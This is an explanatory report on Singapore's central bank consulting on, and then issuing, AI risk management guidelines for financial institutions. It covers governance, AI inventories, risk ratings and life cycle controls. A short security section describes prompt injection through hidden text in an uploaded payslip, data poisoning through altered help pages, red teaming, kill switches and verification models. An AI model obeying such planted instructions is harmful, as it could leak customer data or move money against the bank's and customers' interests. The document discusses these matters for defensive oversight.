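# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2025 consultation on AI risk management guidelines

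## What did MAS propose in November 2025, and what did it build on?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and regulates the country's banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment firms. On 13 November 2025 it opened a public consultation on how those firms should manage the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use, and attached a proposed text, the Draft Guidelines. Comments closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS issued the Final Guidelines on 7 October 2026.

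MAS proposed to apply the Draft Guidelines to every financial institution it regulates. Its announcement, published in Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), extended them to generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and to AI agents, which plan and act with limited human input. *Singapore*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that calculators and other tools whose outputs follow solely from predefined rules do not count as AI. Each institution would scale its efforts in proportion to its size, activities, use of AI and risks.

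MAS grouped its expectations into four areas:

- Oversight: the board and senior management would supervise AI risk and foster a suitable risk culture.
- Risk management systems, policies and procedures: the institution would find out where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date record of those uses (an AI inventory) and rate the risk of each.
- Life cycle controls: safeguards would apply from the selection of data and models through testing and deployment to retirement.
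- Capability and capacity: the institution would need competent staff and adequate technology.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asked respondents ten questions. Two were about the scope of the Draft Guidelines, two about the duties of boards and committees, three about identifying AI, recording it and rating its risk, and one about life cycle controls. In another, MAS asked for comments on anything it had missed, and the last was about a 12-month transition period. No question was specifically about capability and capacity.

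*From principles to practice*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, links the proposal to institutions' wider and more complex use of AI and to the growing risks, including hallucinations (plausible but false output), security vulnerabilities and infringements of personal data. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* adds data leakage and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads. It also reports MAS's view that newer AI technologies multiply older problems such as model error and bias.

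A year earlier, MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) had described the damage AI could cause. An inaccurate risk model can lead to financial losses, and an automated process that behaves unexpectedly can disrupt operations. A weak system for detecting money laundering can put a bank in breach of regulation, and a chatbot that gives customers wrong information can damage the bank's reputation.

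### The legal force of a guideline

MAS sorts the instruments it issues into eight classes, and the website AML-CFT reproduces its description of each. A notice, such as Notice 603 on banks' branches and cash machines, imposes legally binding requirements on a specified class of institutions, and MAS can make a breach a criminal offence. Guidelines set out principles or "best practice standards". MAS encourages institutions to observe the spirit of its guidelines, but contravening them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. How well an institution observes them may still affect MAS's overall risk assessment of it.

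So a firm that ignores a guideline faces consequences mainly through supervision. Hogan Lovells thinks the Draft Guidelines and an industry handbook published in March 2026 make MAS more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections.

A guideline can also matter in court. Under a provision of the Payment Services Act 2019, which LawPlayer reproduces, failure to follow a guideline issued under that provision does not in itself expose anyone to criminal proceedings. But any party to a civil or criminal case, such as a claimant suing a payment firm, may rely on the failure as tending to establish or negate liability.

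### The FEAT principles and their aftermath

The Draft Guidelines descend from a much shorter document. On 12 November 2018, seven years and a day before the consultation opened, MAS released principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI and data analytics in finance, known as the FEAT principles. It had written them together with the industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018) describes them as probably the first guidelines of their kind from a central bank or financial regulator. There are 14, and FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints them in full. In paraphrase:

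| Head | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Fairness (4) | Avoid systematically disadvantaging individuals or groups unless it can justify the decisions; justify any use of personal attributes as inputs; regularly check data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias; regularly check that models behave as intended |
| Ethics (2) | Keep its use of AI in line with its own ethical standards and codes; hold AI-driven decisions to at least the standards it sets for human ones |
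| Accountability (5) | Have an appropriate internal authority approve the use; answer for bought-in models as well as its own; keep management and the board aware; give people channels to enquire, appeal and ask for a review; consider verified, relevant data that they supply for the review |
| Transparency (3) | Tell people proactively that it uses AI; explain on request what data it used and how the data affected the decision; explain on request what consequences the decision may have |

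For example, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans needs a justification for including the applicant's age. If a rejected applicant asks why, the bank should explain clearly which data it used and how they affected the result.

PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), written within weeks of the principles' release, pointed out that MAS had neither defined "justified" nor set criteria for it, so each firm would have to do so in its own governance framework. It also found little guidance on which appeal channels to offer, when an appeal should succeed, or how thorough a review should be. PwC was selling help with these tasks, but the gaps are evident in the text of the principles. PwC read the principles as a "rough blueprint" for future regulation, which it thought might be a few years away. MAS's 2018 principles also called for firms to calibrate their measures to the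 materiality of the decisions, an early form of the proportionality in the Draft Guidelines.

To close the gaps, MAS first began working with an industry consortium in November 2019 on the Veritas initiative, which developed ways for institutions to test their systems against the FEAT principles. The fairness method had five parts, including looking for unintended bias in data and models, measuring disadvantage and justifying the use of personal attributes (Li, 2021). In February 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 members, released five white papers and an open-source toolkit, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022). DataGuidance's *Singapore* reports that in June 2022 MAS published a review of how certain institutions had implemented the fairness principles in their policies and AI systems.

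ChatGPT had appeared by the end of that year. Most of the FEAT principles concern decisions about people, so they apply less well to systems that draft text or write code. Project MindForge, an offshoot of Veritas, examined the risks and opportunities of generative AI. Its first phase, conducted with a consortium of banks, produced a risk framework in November 2023. In July 2024 MAS published a paper on cyber threats from generative AI, covering deepfakes, phishing and attacks on the models that institutions deploy.

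### The 2024 review of banks

The Draft Guidelines draw most directly on the information paper that MAS published on 5 December 2024 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, 2024). In mid-2024, MAS had reviewed how "selected banks" managed the risks of their AI models. This was a thematic review, in which a supervisor examines one subject across several firms. MAS did not name the banks or say how many there were, and it described its method only in general terms.

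MAS set out to collect good practices for the rest of the industry. It attributed these practices to "most banks", "some banks" or "one bank", and recorded few failings. The findings therefore show what a well-run bank does, but give little evidence of how often banks fall short.

On governance, MAS found that most banks had reviewed their policies and updated them where necessary. Several had also created forums in which staff from risk, compliance, technology, audit and the business lines oversee AI together. Most had adopted statements on responsible use, and some had also mapped these statements to particular controls, and each control to the function responsible for it.

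Most banks kept a formal AI inventory that recorded details such as each system's purpose, jurisdiction, risk rating, approvals and responsible staff. The inventory mainly helps banks ensure that each AI is used only for the purpose they approved. For instance, a model approved in one country should not automatically count as approved in another, because the data and assumptions may differ. MAS identified as a weakness that a small number of banks still kept their inventories in spreadsheets, which go out of date more easily and cannot automatically track approvals or the links between systems.

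Most banks rated each AI's risk materiality to decide how strict to be with it. They considered its impact on the bank, its customers and others; how complex the technology was or how new its use was; and how much the bank relied on it, which depended on how much autonomy the AI had and how closely people were involved. Banks could then use the rating to decide how deeply to validate and monitor the AI.

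Most banks required developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and some made them build a simpler "challenger" model to measure how much the complexity improved performance. Banks also tested models by comparing results across customer groups and trying inputs outside the range of the training data. Where a system could significantly affect individuals, most banks applied the first FEAT principle by formally assessing whether the system might systematically disadvantage particular groups.

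Banks differed on who should check the developers' work. One bank had independent validators check all its AI, with the depth of the check depending on the risk rating. Most others reserved independent validation for higher-risk AI and used peer review for the rest, usually by colleagues who were not independent of the developers, such as another team in the same reporting line. MAS did not criticise this, and said peer review provided "some degree of challenge". That seems fair for low-risk tools, provided the risk rating is right.

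The banks were still at an early stage with generative AI. They were exploring it mainly to help staff with tasks such as coding and summarising, and most did not let it deal directly with customers without a human in the loop. Most filtered inputs and outputs, for example to remove personal information or catch toxic language. The more advanced banks tested the model by itself, the model on the bank's own tasks, and the complete system. A model that scores well on a public benchmark may still summarise customer complaints poorly, so MAS advised building test sets from the bank's own records or from summaries written by experts.

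MAS was more candid here about what banks could not yet do. There are too many possible inputs and outputs to test comprehensively, and there is often no reliable answer to compare an output with. Outside providers had trained most of the models, and banks might lack information about the training data and testing. There were generally no established methods for explaining the outputs or assessing their fairness. Several institutions might also depend on the same underlying model, so a single fault could affect many of them.

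MAS had reviewed only banks, but it wrote that the good practices should generally apply to other financial institutions, which "should take reference from these" when developing and deploying AI. It also said it was considering supervisory guidance for all financial institutions the following year.

### From good practice to supervisory expectation

The risk rating shows most clearly how the Draft Guidelines turned practices described in the 2024 paper into proposed expectations. MAS reported in 2024 that most banks considered impact, complexity and reliance. According to Baker McKenzie, the Draft Guidelines made these three factors the minimum that any institution's assessment should cover. MAS also built on the oversight forums described in the paper, proposing that an institution set up a dedicated cross-functional committee if its overall exposure to AI risk is material.

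Firms were already accountable for AI models from outside providers under the FEAT principles, which cover the point in a single sentence. By 2024 banks were testing such models themselves and updating contracts to include audit rights and notice of new AI features. In November 2025 MAS proposed that controls on third-party AI match the risk of the use that depends on it. Hogan Lovells concludes that relying on a provider does not reduce an institution's own accountability.

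MAS proposed that institutions define what a "fair" outcome is and put controls in place against harmful bias and discrimination. This is more demanding than the 2018 wording, since an institution without a definition would now fall short of an expectation. But the definition is still left to the institution, as PwC had found it was seven years earlier, so two banks could set different standards for the same kind of loan and both satisfy the draft. MAS presented the Draft Guidelines as a complement to the FEAT principles, so the older provisions on appeals and explanations to customers would continue.

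Much of the content was familiar to any bank that had read the 2024 information paper, but the scope was less familiar. The FEAT principles had also addressed the whole sector, but the OECD's *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency* describes their subject as decision-making in the provision of financial products and services. The Draft Guidelines also covered internal uses, as well as AI agents, which had no section of their own in the 2024 paper. Even an institution that barely uses AI would need a basic policy on it.

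The Draft Guidelines also differ in status from the 2024 paper, which an institution could read as a description of what good banks do. The draft states what MAS expects, and MAS can consider how well an institution observes the guidelines when assessing its risk. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* calls the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but refers to detailed controls that institutions "must adopt" and predicts major compliance work. "Must" overstates the legal force of a guideline, but it is probably about right as a forecast of how compliance departments would read one from their own supervisor.

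## How would an institution decide which AI needs control, and who would answer for it?

Under the Draft Guidelines, a financial institution would rate the risk of each use of AI to decide which uses need strict control, and its board and senior management would answer for the result. The more an institution's business relied on AI, the more of this procedure it would need.

### Full framework or basic policies

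MAS defined AI broadly. The law firm Bird & Bird says the draft covers models and systems that learn or infer from inputs to produce outputs such as predictions, summaries or decisions. MAS also distinguished between models, systems and use cases. A model turns data and assumptions into outputs, a system may combine several models with other components, and a use case is the real-world setting in which a firm applies them. One language model could therefore serve several use cases with very different risks.

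MAS explained in paragraph 1.5 of the Draft Guidelines and an Annex how to apply the text proportionately. The main distinction is between AI integrated into business processes and lighter use. Baker McKenzie reports that an institution with integrated AI would need at least policies and procedures for overseeing it, a way of identifying it, a risk assessment and an inventory. The institution could scale the other expectations, such as life cycle controls and technology infrastructure, to the AI it has.

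An institution that makes lighter use of AI would need only basic policies. In *Consultation*, a guide from the compliance firm Waystone, Genesan (2026) expects these to cover which uses the institution allows and forbids, who is responsible for them, and how the institution checks and reviews them.

The Annex gives examples of AI uses that need lighter control and of uses that need more. Paragraph 3 puts summarising research papers in the lighter group, while paragraph 4(b) mentions IT helpdesk bots and contract review tools. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) discussed these examples in its response to the consultation. It took the helpdesk bots and contract review tools to be in scope, since it asked MAS to lighten the obligations on them.

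All three are internal tools, so the distinction cannot simply be between internal and customer-facing uses. ASIFMA found the reason for excluding research summaries unclear. The reason may be dependence, since paragraph 2(a) of the Annex refers to AI on which a firm is "materially dependent". An analyst can read the paper if a summariser fails, but a firm may have too few staff to answer questions if a helpdesk bot fails.

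Risk can also bring a use into the full framework. As ASIFMA reads footnote 33 of the draft, institutions should treat a high-risk use as integrated, especially in critical business lines or regulated activities. The test is slightly circular, because a firm has to judge the risk of a use before it knows whether it needs a formal procedure for judging risk. Even a light user would therefore have to make a rough assessment. ASIFMA also points out that footnote 13 suggests the life cycle controls may still apply to light use.

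In their summaries, the law firm Baker McKenzie describes MAS as sorting institutions into two kinds, while the law firm Hogan Lovells describes it as sorting uses of AI into two kinds. The difference matters for a large bank that relies on AI for lending and also lets its analysts summarise papers with it. The summariser needs only basic policies if MAS was sorting uses, but if it was sorting institutions, the bank needs the full framework and may also have to list the summariser in its inventory. ASIFMA asked MAS whether the exclusions in the Annex also applied to the inventory.

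Many financial institutions in Singapore belong to foreign groups that already have rules on AI. Mondaq reports that the draft would let their branches and subsidiaries use the parent's risk management framework, and Bird & Bird says the framework would have to meet MAS's expectations. A Singapore branch could adopt its head office's method for rating AI, but would have to add anything MAS expects that the method leaves out, such as how much staff rely on the output. It was less clear whether a head office committee could also oversee the branch's AI, and ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that it could.

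### The board, senior management and the committee

MAS gave the board and senior management several shared duties. According to Baker McKenzie, they should supervise AI risk, foster a suitable culture, and make sure that the use of AI does not stop the institution from meeting MAS's other expectations. They should also check that existing risk frameworks deal adequately with AI, and ensure consistent standards, clear accountability and coordination across the institution.

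Fintech News Singapore, a trade publication, separates the two roles:

- The board should understand how AI fits the institution's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take. It should also challenge major decisions about AI before approving them.
- Senior management should turn the board's expectations into daily practice by creating structures, designing policies and making sure that the staff who oversee AI have the right skills.

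A bank's board might decide that a person must review any mortgage application before an AI can refuse it. Senior managers would then write the procedure, train the reviewers and tell the board how often the reviewers overrule the model. Genesan advises institutions to add AI risk thresholds to their existing frameworks, along with rules for reporting incidents and escalating problems. Without a threshold, managers would have little basis for deciding which problems to report to the board.

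The draft probably divided responsibilities less clearly. ASIFMA thought that section 2 gave boards overly detailed responsibilities and wanted MAS to say plainly that boards could delegate implementation and daily oversight.

The Final Guidelines keep institutions accountable for AI from outside suppliers, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

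MAS proposed a cross-functional committee for institutions with material exposure to AI risk. The case for it is that a single system can cause problems for several departments, and each might look only at its own part. For example, a chatbot may give misleading financial advice, which concerns compliance, and may also reveal customer data to someone who manipulates it, which concerns security.

MAS left open how an institution should measure its overall exposure and asked respondents for their views. Counting high-risk systems would not be enough, because ten moderately risky systems that run on the same supplier's model could all fail at once. Fintech News Singapore understood the proposal to apply where AI plays a large role in areas such as lending, trading, compliance, advice or fraud detection. ASIFMA asked for examples or criteria and objected to having to create a new committee.

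### Finding the AI and recording it

Institutions would first identify their AI, then record it in an inventory and assess its risks, three steps that MAS had covered in its 2024 information paper. MAS proposed that institutions adopt clear definitions, criteria and processes, with systems to support them, so that every department identifies AI in the same way. Otherwise the marketing team might call a tool "analytics" while the lending team called a similar one AI, and only the lending team's tool would go through the risk assessment.

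Fintech News Singapore writes that a surprising number of institutions do not realise how many of their tools count as AI, though it gives no figures. It suggests looking for AI features inside commercial software and small decision engines in customer-facing teams. ASIFMA read the draft as covering AI that an institution buys, AI that a supplier uses to provide a service, and AI that a supplier later adds to a service. Suppliers therefore make the search harder, and a single survey would soon be out of date because their services can change.

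MAS wanted a designated control function, a department such as risk management or compliance that checks the work of the business, to be responsible for identifying AI. This makes sense because a sales team that declares a new tool as AI creates extra work for itself, so it has a reason not to declare it. Paragraph 3.3 of the draft also mentions attestation, in which staff formally confirm that something is true. ASIFMA was unsure what staff would have to confirm, which control function MAS had in mind, and whether institutions should find AI by using automated tools, asking staff, or both.

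The institution would then record what it found in the AI inventory. Mondaq lists the details each entry should capture. The table shows how a bank might fill them in, using invented entries for a model that decides personal loan applications.

| Attribute | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide applications for personal loans |
| Scope | Retail customers in Singapore |
| Model type | Statistical model trained on past loans |
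| Data used | Income, existing debts, repayment history |
| Dependencies | Credit bureau data; loan-processing software |
| Life cycle status | In use |
| Risk materiality rating | High |
| Validation status | Validated; next review due in six months |
| Roles | Owner in retail lending; validator in risk management |
| Documentation | Links to test results and approvals |

The recorded roles assign responsibility to named people below senior management. The recorded dependencies let the bank see what else is at risk when something fails. If the credit bureau sends faulty data, for example, the bank can look up every model that uses it. Baker McKenzie adds that institutions should regularly review whether the recorded attributes still suit newer technologies. A bank might want to record which software an AI agent can operate, for instance, and what it may do without approval.

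An institution would also have to decide what counts as one entry in its inventory, which the draft describes as covering "use cases, systems or models". If a bank runs its research summariser and its customer chatbot on the same language model, an inventory of models contains one entry for both and has no obvious place for two risk ratings. An inventory of use cases avoids this problem but is longer. ASIFMA similarly asked whether several AI agents on one underlying system would need separate entries. It also worried about the work of recording every minor use in full.

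### Rating the risk

MAS proposed that each institution set its own method for assessing risk materiality, based on the nature of its business. The method would have to cover at least impact (the consequences if the AI failed), complexity (of the technology, its application and its data) and reliance (the AI's autonomy and how closely people oversee it).

Fintech News Singapore places models that influence loan approvals or money laundering checks among those with higher impact. Genesan mentions opaque models and data problems when discussing complexity. ASIFMA's response indicates that the draft classed all AI agents as complex. ASIFMA objected to that, and more generally to giving complexity the same weight as impact and reliance.

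The institution would rate each use twice, for inherent risk materiality before any controls and for residual risk materiality once the controls are in place. The obvious approach is to base the strength of the controls on the inherent rating and use the residual rating to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a bank based its controls on the residual rating, a well-controlled model would look safe, and the bank might remove the controls that made it safe.

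Human oversight could be counted twice in this scheme. It lowers reliance on the AI, which is part of the inherent risk rating, but it is also a control. A bank that credited the same reviewer in both places would understate the residual risk.

An institution would first decide which controls are relevant to an AI, then apply them according to its risk materiality rating. Tests for unfair treatment of customers, for example, have little relevance to a tool that summarises economics papers, even if the bank tests its accuracy thoroughly. Baker McKenzie reports that the rating would affect how fully an AI's decisions must be explained and how much the AI is tested. High-risk AI would also need a contingency plan.

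According to Digital Policy Alert, the parts of the Final Guidelines on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the parts on life cycle controls and capability take effect a year later. Institutions can therefore finish rating their AI before they have to match controls to those ratings.

### An illustration with three tools

Suppose a bank has three tools: a generative AI system that summarises research papers for its analysts, a generative chatbot that answers customers' questions, and the loan model from the inventory above. The bank rates each tool low, medium or high on each dimension. The bank, its method and its ratings are invented.

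| Tool | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Inherent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research summariser | Low: an analyst can check a doubtful summary against the paper | High: nobody can fully trace how the model produces its text | Low: the analyst decides what to use | Low |
| Customer chatbot | Medium: a wrong answer about fees could cost customers money | High: the model is opaque and customers can type anything | Medium: it replies without approval, but cannot change accounts, and customers can reach staff | Medium |
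| Loan model | High: errors could deny people credit unfairly or cause losses | Low: it has few inputs, and staff can trace the effect of each | High: it decides most applications by itself | High |

The overall rating depends on how the bank combines the three dimensions. If it counted low as one point, medium as two and high as three, and added them up, the summariser would score five, mostly because of its complexity, and the chatbot and the loan model would both score seven. That tie would be strange, since a wrongly refused loan usually matters more than a wrong answer that a customer can check with staff.

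The bank in the table instead starts from impact and raises the rating by one level only if complexity and reliance are both high. Under this rule, the loan model gets the highest rating although it is the simplest of the three. Both rules cover all three dimensions on MAS's list, so two banks could each cover the full list and still rate the same chatbot differently. ASIFMA noticed a related gap in paragraphs 3.8 to 3.11 of the draft, which give criteria for assessing materiality but do not define the term.

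Basic policies might be enough for the summariser, since it resembles the Annex's example of lighter use. The chatbot would need testing and monitoring in proportion to its medium rating. The loan model would need the strictest treatment, in line with Bird & Bird's expectation of tougher standards for credit decisions, underwriting and financial advice.

The ratings can also change while the technology stays the same. If the bank lets the chatbot transfer money without approval, the bank's reliance on it becomes high and the chatbot's overall rating rises to high. If analysts stop opening the papers and trust the summaries, the summariser moves from low to medium. The bank would miss the second change if it reviewed its ratings only when someone altered the software.

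## What controls would apply to an AI system, including generative AI?

MAS's Draft Guidelines set out controls for every stage of an AI system's life, and Baker McKenzie lists twelve areas that they cover. None is specific to generative AI or AI agents, so the same list would apply to a chatbot and a credit model, as strictly as each system's risk rating requires.

The customer chatbot that the invented bank rated medium raises most of the problems. Suppose the chatbot answers questions about fees, cards and loans using a language model rented from an outside provider.

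MAS's expectations are high-level, and institutions would have to find their own methods. Many such methods are in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which ten banks wrote with help from MAS and the consultancy Accenture. The banks drew on more than thirty uses of generative AI at their own institutions and arrived at nine "guardrails", such as filtering, adversarial testing and human review. The cover is dated May 2025, six months before the draft appeared, but Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published for Singapore* gives the publication date as 24 March 2026. The banks therefore probably did not have the Draft Guidelines when they wrote the handbook. Their handbook is separate from the one in MAS's own toolkit, which came out four days earlier.

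### Data and fairness

MAS proposed that data be fit for purpose, representative and of high quality, and that rules govern who owns it and who may use it. A credit model trained on unrepresentative data, such as records of salaried borrowers only, may misjudge the self-employed.

The bank with the chatbot did not choose the model's training data and probably cannot inspect it. The Association of Banks in Singapore treats such data as beyond banks' current control. But the bank controls the documents that the chatbot consults. The association recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages in trusted sources and passes them to the model along with the customer's question. This makes hallucination less likely, but the chatbot can still give wrong answers if the bank's files are wrong, for example if the fee schedule is out of date.

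An institution would check for unfairness, by its own definition, throughout the AI system's life cycle. The draft uses the term "protected attributes", which ASIFMA asked MAS to define for Singapore. Removing such an attribute from the data may not be enough, because other data can indicate it, as a first name can indicate a person's sex.

The chatbot could treat customers unequally even though it doesn't refuse anyone a loan. It might answer better in English than in Tamil, or steer some customers toward unsuitable products, a risk that Genesan mentions. The bank could ask it the same questions in Singapore's four official languages and compare the error rates.

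### Explanations and human oversight

Transparency means telling people that AI is involved, and explainability means being able to give reasons for its output. Without them, a customer who receives a wrong answer has little basis for challenging it. An institution could decide how much of each it needs by considering how far the final decision depends on the AI and how much that decision affects customers.

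The association recommends clear notices that a customer is dealing with AI, warnings that it can be wrong, and links to the source of an answer, which a customer can use to check a fee, for example. But a link does not explain how the model arrived at its wording, and the association says explainability is also beyond banks' current control. A bank could therefore be very open about using a language model and still be unable to explain a particular output. This matters much more when a customer is refused a mortgage than when they ask about fees.

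Human oversight guards against errors that people miss or don't feel able to stop. Hogan Lovells reports that institutions would have to give the people who oversee AI the necessary skills and authority, and design systems that make oversight possible. In the association's examples, periodic checks may be enough for a system that directs users to forms, while one that approves reimbursements may need comprehensive human monitoring.

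A bank would pass a chatbot's difficult conversations to staff, read a sample of the rest afterwards, and contact customers who had received a wrong answer. Staff can't approve every reply beforehand because the chatbot is supposed to answer at once.

### AI from outside providers

A bank that uses a third-party model knows mainly what the provider chooses to disclose, and the provider can change the model at any time. Under paragraph 4.11 of MAS's draft, an institution would remain accountable for third-party AI, and its controls for taking on, developing and deploying it would have to match the risk. The institution would also assess how open the provider is about its handling of key risks.

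If a provider disclosed too little, the institution would perform "compensatory testing to address informational gaps". MAS had already described this practice in its 2024 information paper. According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, MAS also suggested in that paper that banks extend the controls on their own AI to third-party AI as far as practical.

Suppose the bank asks the provider how well the model handles Malay and receives results only from tests in English. Staff could write several hundred typical customer questions in Malay, agree on the right answers and see how often the chatbot gets them wrong. If it does badly, the bank could offer it only in English or choose another model. Mondaq's account of the draft also includes testing with an institution's own data.

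Such tests show how a model behaves, but they can't show whether the provider had the right to use its training data or whether it keeps customers' messages. For that, the bank needs contractual promises and a right to audit them, which Mondaq also mentions. ASIFMA asked how MAS would define an "inadequate" disclosure. The answer matters because MAS had noted gaps in banks' information in 2024.

Paragraph 4.11 also covers notice of changes. A supplier may add an AI feature to ordinary office software, so a bank that never bought AI is now using it. A provider may also replace the model behind the chatbot with one that is better on average but worse at questions about loans. ASIFMA's response indicates that institutions would have to handle notification of such updates and assess their impact.

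A firm depends on its supplier to tell it when a model changes, and a small payments firm has little bargaining power with a global cloud company. The small firm can partly protect itself by asking the chatbot the same few hundred questions every night, since a sudden change in the results suggests that the provider has altered something. If the contract allows, the firm can also stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one.

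Mondaq's summary also covers concentration, the supply chain and contingency plans. If the bank's chatbot, research summariser and coding assistant all run on one provider's model, the bank would see this in the dependencies recorded in its AI inventory. It could then arrange for staff to take over if the model failed, or keep a second model ready. It would have to test the second model separately, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another. It would also have to check the providers' own suppliers, since two AI companies may rent computers from the same cloud provider and fail together.

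Sector-wide dependence is harder to address through guidelines for individual institutions. If most banks relied on the same model and had the same backup, each could have a sensible plan, but the backup might still fail if they all switched to it at once.

### Choosing and testing the system

An institution would consider the objectives and risks of each use when selecting algorithms and data features. ASIFMA's comments on paragraph 4.12 suggest that it would also have to document the choice. This guards against using a complicated model where a simple one would do. ASIFMA advises banks to compare candidates, including smaller language models, on cost, performance and unwanted behaviour such as bias. A bank might decide that its chatbot should give a stored answer to any question about fees and generate text only for other questions. ASIFMA also says that banks should not pursue a use they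 cannot afford to run responsibly.

The institution would add guardrails where testing revealed weaknesses. BABL AI's *MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* mentions independent validation and stress testing for higher-risk uses. For generative AI, the association recommends red teaming, in which testers, often from outside the development team, try to provoke false, offensive or confidential output. It also suggests a verification tool, often a second language model, that checks each reply before the user sees it and can reject it, have it rewritten or add a caveat.

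Suppose the chatbot drafts 10,000 replies a day, of which 1% are wrong. If the tool catches 80% of the wrong replies but also blocks 2% of the right ones, it would block 80 wrong replies and 198 right ones each day.

- It blocks 80 wrong replies and 198 right ones, so most of what it blocks was fine.
- Twenty wrong replies still reach customers every day.
- If staff read 200 of the delivered replies at random, they will find a wrong one only about every two or three days.

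The figures are invented, but when errors are this rare, random checks alone would find problems slowly. The bank would learn more by concentrating its checks on risky topics and on replies that customers had marked as unhelpful. The association recommends collecting such feedback.

### Security, shutdown and AI agents

MAS proposed that institutions run AI in secure environments, restrict access by role, and guard against cybersecurity problems and disruptions at suppliers. BABL AI reports that the draft also mentions adversarial attacks as a risk of generative AI.

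Prompt injection is one such attack. A fraudster might upload a payslip containing hidden text that tells the chatbot to ignore its rules. Another is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker could do something similar to the chatbot by altering the help pages it consults. Data leakage can happen without an attacker, for example if the chatbot shows one customer another's balance, or if the bank sends the provider more personal information than it should.

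The association left data leakage and cybersecurity to other committees, although its filters can mask personal information and its red teaming includes prompt injection. Filters will miss some attacks, so it is safer to limit what the chatbot can access. If it can open only the logged-in customer's records, no message will make it reveal anyone else's. The 2024 information paper described similar precautions, including private clouds and limits on generative AI's access to sensitive information.

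The draft also refers to "kill switches", which disable a system immediately. ASIFMA asked when MAS would expect one and when a milder measure would be enough, such as slowing the system down, sending its work elsewhere or turning off a single function. A kill switch for the chatbot is fairly simple, because the bank can take it offline and send customers to staff.

AI agents are harder to stop safely. If an agent is moving money between accounts, switching it off halfway may leave a payment made but not recorded. Prompt injection is also more serious, because a manipulated agent can act on the instruction as well as give a bad answer. Errors build up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

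According to BABL AI, MAS thinks more autonomous agents could create further operational and security risks and require new safeguards. MAS plans to consult on these safeguards in 2027 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

### From final review to retirement

An institution would document how it developed an AI system in enough detail for an independent reviewer or auditor to understand it and potentially replicate its results. Without that record, the institution may be unable to find out later why the system went wrong. Exact replication is often unrealistic for generative AI, since the same question can produce different answers and the provider may withdraw the model. If a customer complains about advice from six months ago, the bank needs at least a record of the conversation, the model version, the model's instructions and the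 documents it used.

Before deployment, the system would undergo an independent review, since people who have spent months on a project may overlook its faults or want to launch it anyway. It would also undergo a technology and cybersecurity review. ASIFMA's comments on paragraph 4.22 indicate that this second review would cover matters such as network security, resilience and the ability to recover from a failure. The bank might then offer the chatbot to a few hundred customers before releasing it to everyone. ASIFMA asked MAS which controls should be in place before such a pilot.

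After launch, the institution would monitor all its AI, including third-party AI, and periodically review the combined risk. A system that passed its tests can perform worse as products, customers or the underlying model change. The association advises banks to decide in advance what they will do if performance falls below a set level, such as returning to an older version, switching to a backup model or having people do the work. For the chatbot, the trigger could be a rise in errors on the nightly questions.

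Changes to a deployed system would need controls too. If the bank wanted the chatbot to raise customers' card limits, the bank should reassess the chatbot's risk and test it again. MAS also proposed controls for retiring AI that an institution no longer needs or that has become too risky. The bank would have to revoke the chatbot's access to customer records and keep the conversations in case customers complain later.

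### The handbook's two case studies

The association's worked examples cover two common uses: document extraction and summarisation, and code generation. They do not include a customer chatbot, another common use.

Banks use the first to search internal manuals, brief call-centre staff and pick out facts for customer identity checks. The association considers everyday office summaries low-risk, but would apply much stricter controls when a summary feeds into a lending decision or an identity check.

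Code generators write and test software, and translate programs from old languages such as COBOL. The association expects banks mostly to license them from large cloud companies. Since the same tool can correct a typing error or write part of a payment system, the association suggests some guardrails for all users and more for high-risk work.

| Guardrail | Extraction and summarisation | Code generation |
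|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Tell the model to cite sources; regenerate irrelevant summaries | Scan the code for known security flaws |
| Customised model, for higher-risk uses | Train it further on documents with human-written summaries | Train it further on good internal code |
| Red teaming | Check whether a user's suggestions distort the summary | Request insecure code or impossible features |
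| Monitoring | Compare the meaning of the summary with the source | Track errors and efficiency |
| Human review | Check samples, or everything in very high-risk uses | Review all code before it goes live |

In both cases, the association recommends setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. This makes output more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the model may repeat the same mistake. Comparing meanings can also miss errors, because a summary that changes "no history of default" to "a history of default" is still very similar to the original and might pass. A person should therefore check important facts, especially in a lending decision.

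Code is easier to verify because staff can run it, so the association considers it particularly suitable for red teaming. Staff can manage to review all the code when an AI assistant writes a few lines at a time, but if it translates an entire banking system, the review could take far longer than the translation.

### Staff skills and infrastructure

MAS's fourth area, capability and capacity, covers the people and technology behind these controls. Institutions would use recruitment, training and regular reviews to ensure that those who develop or deploy AI are competent and behave properly. The association recommends separate, continuing training for leaders, developers, system owners and other employees. For example, the people who read the chatbot's conversations need to know the bank's products well enough to recognise a convincing wrong answer.

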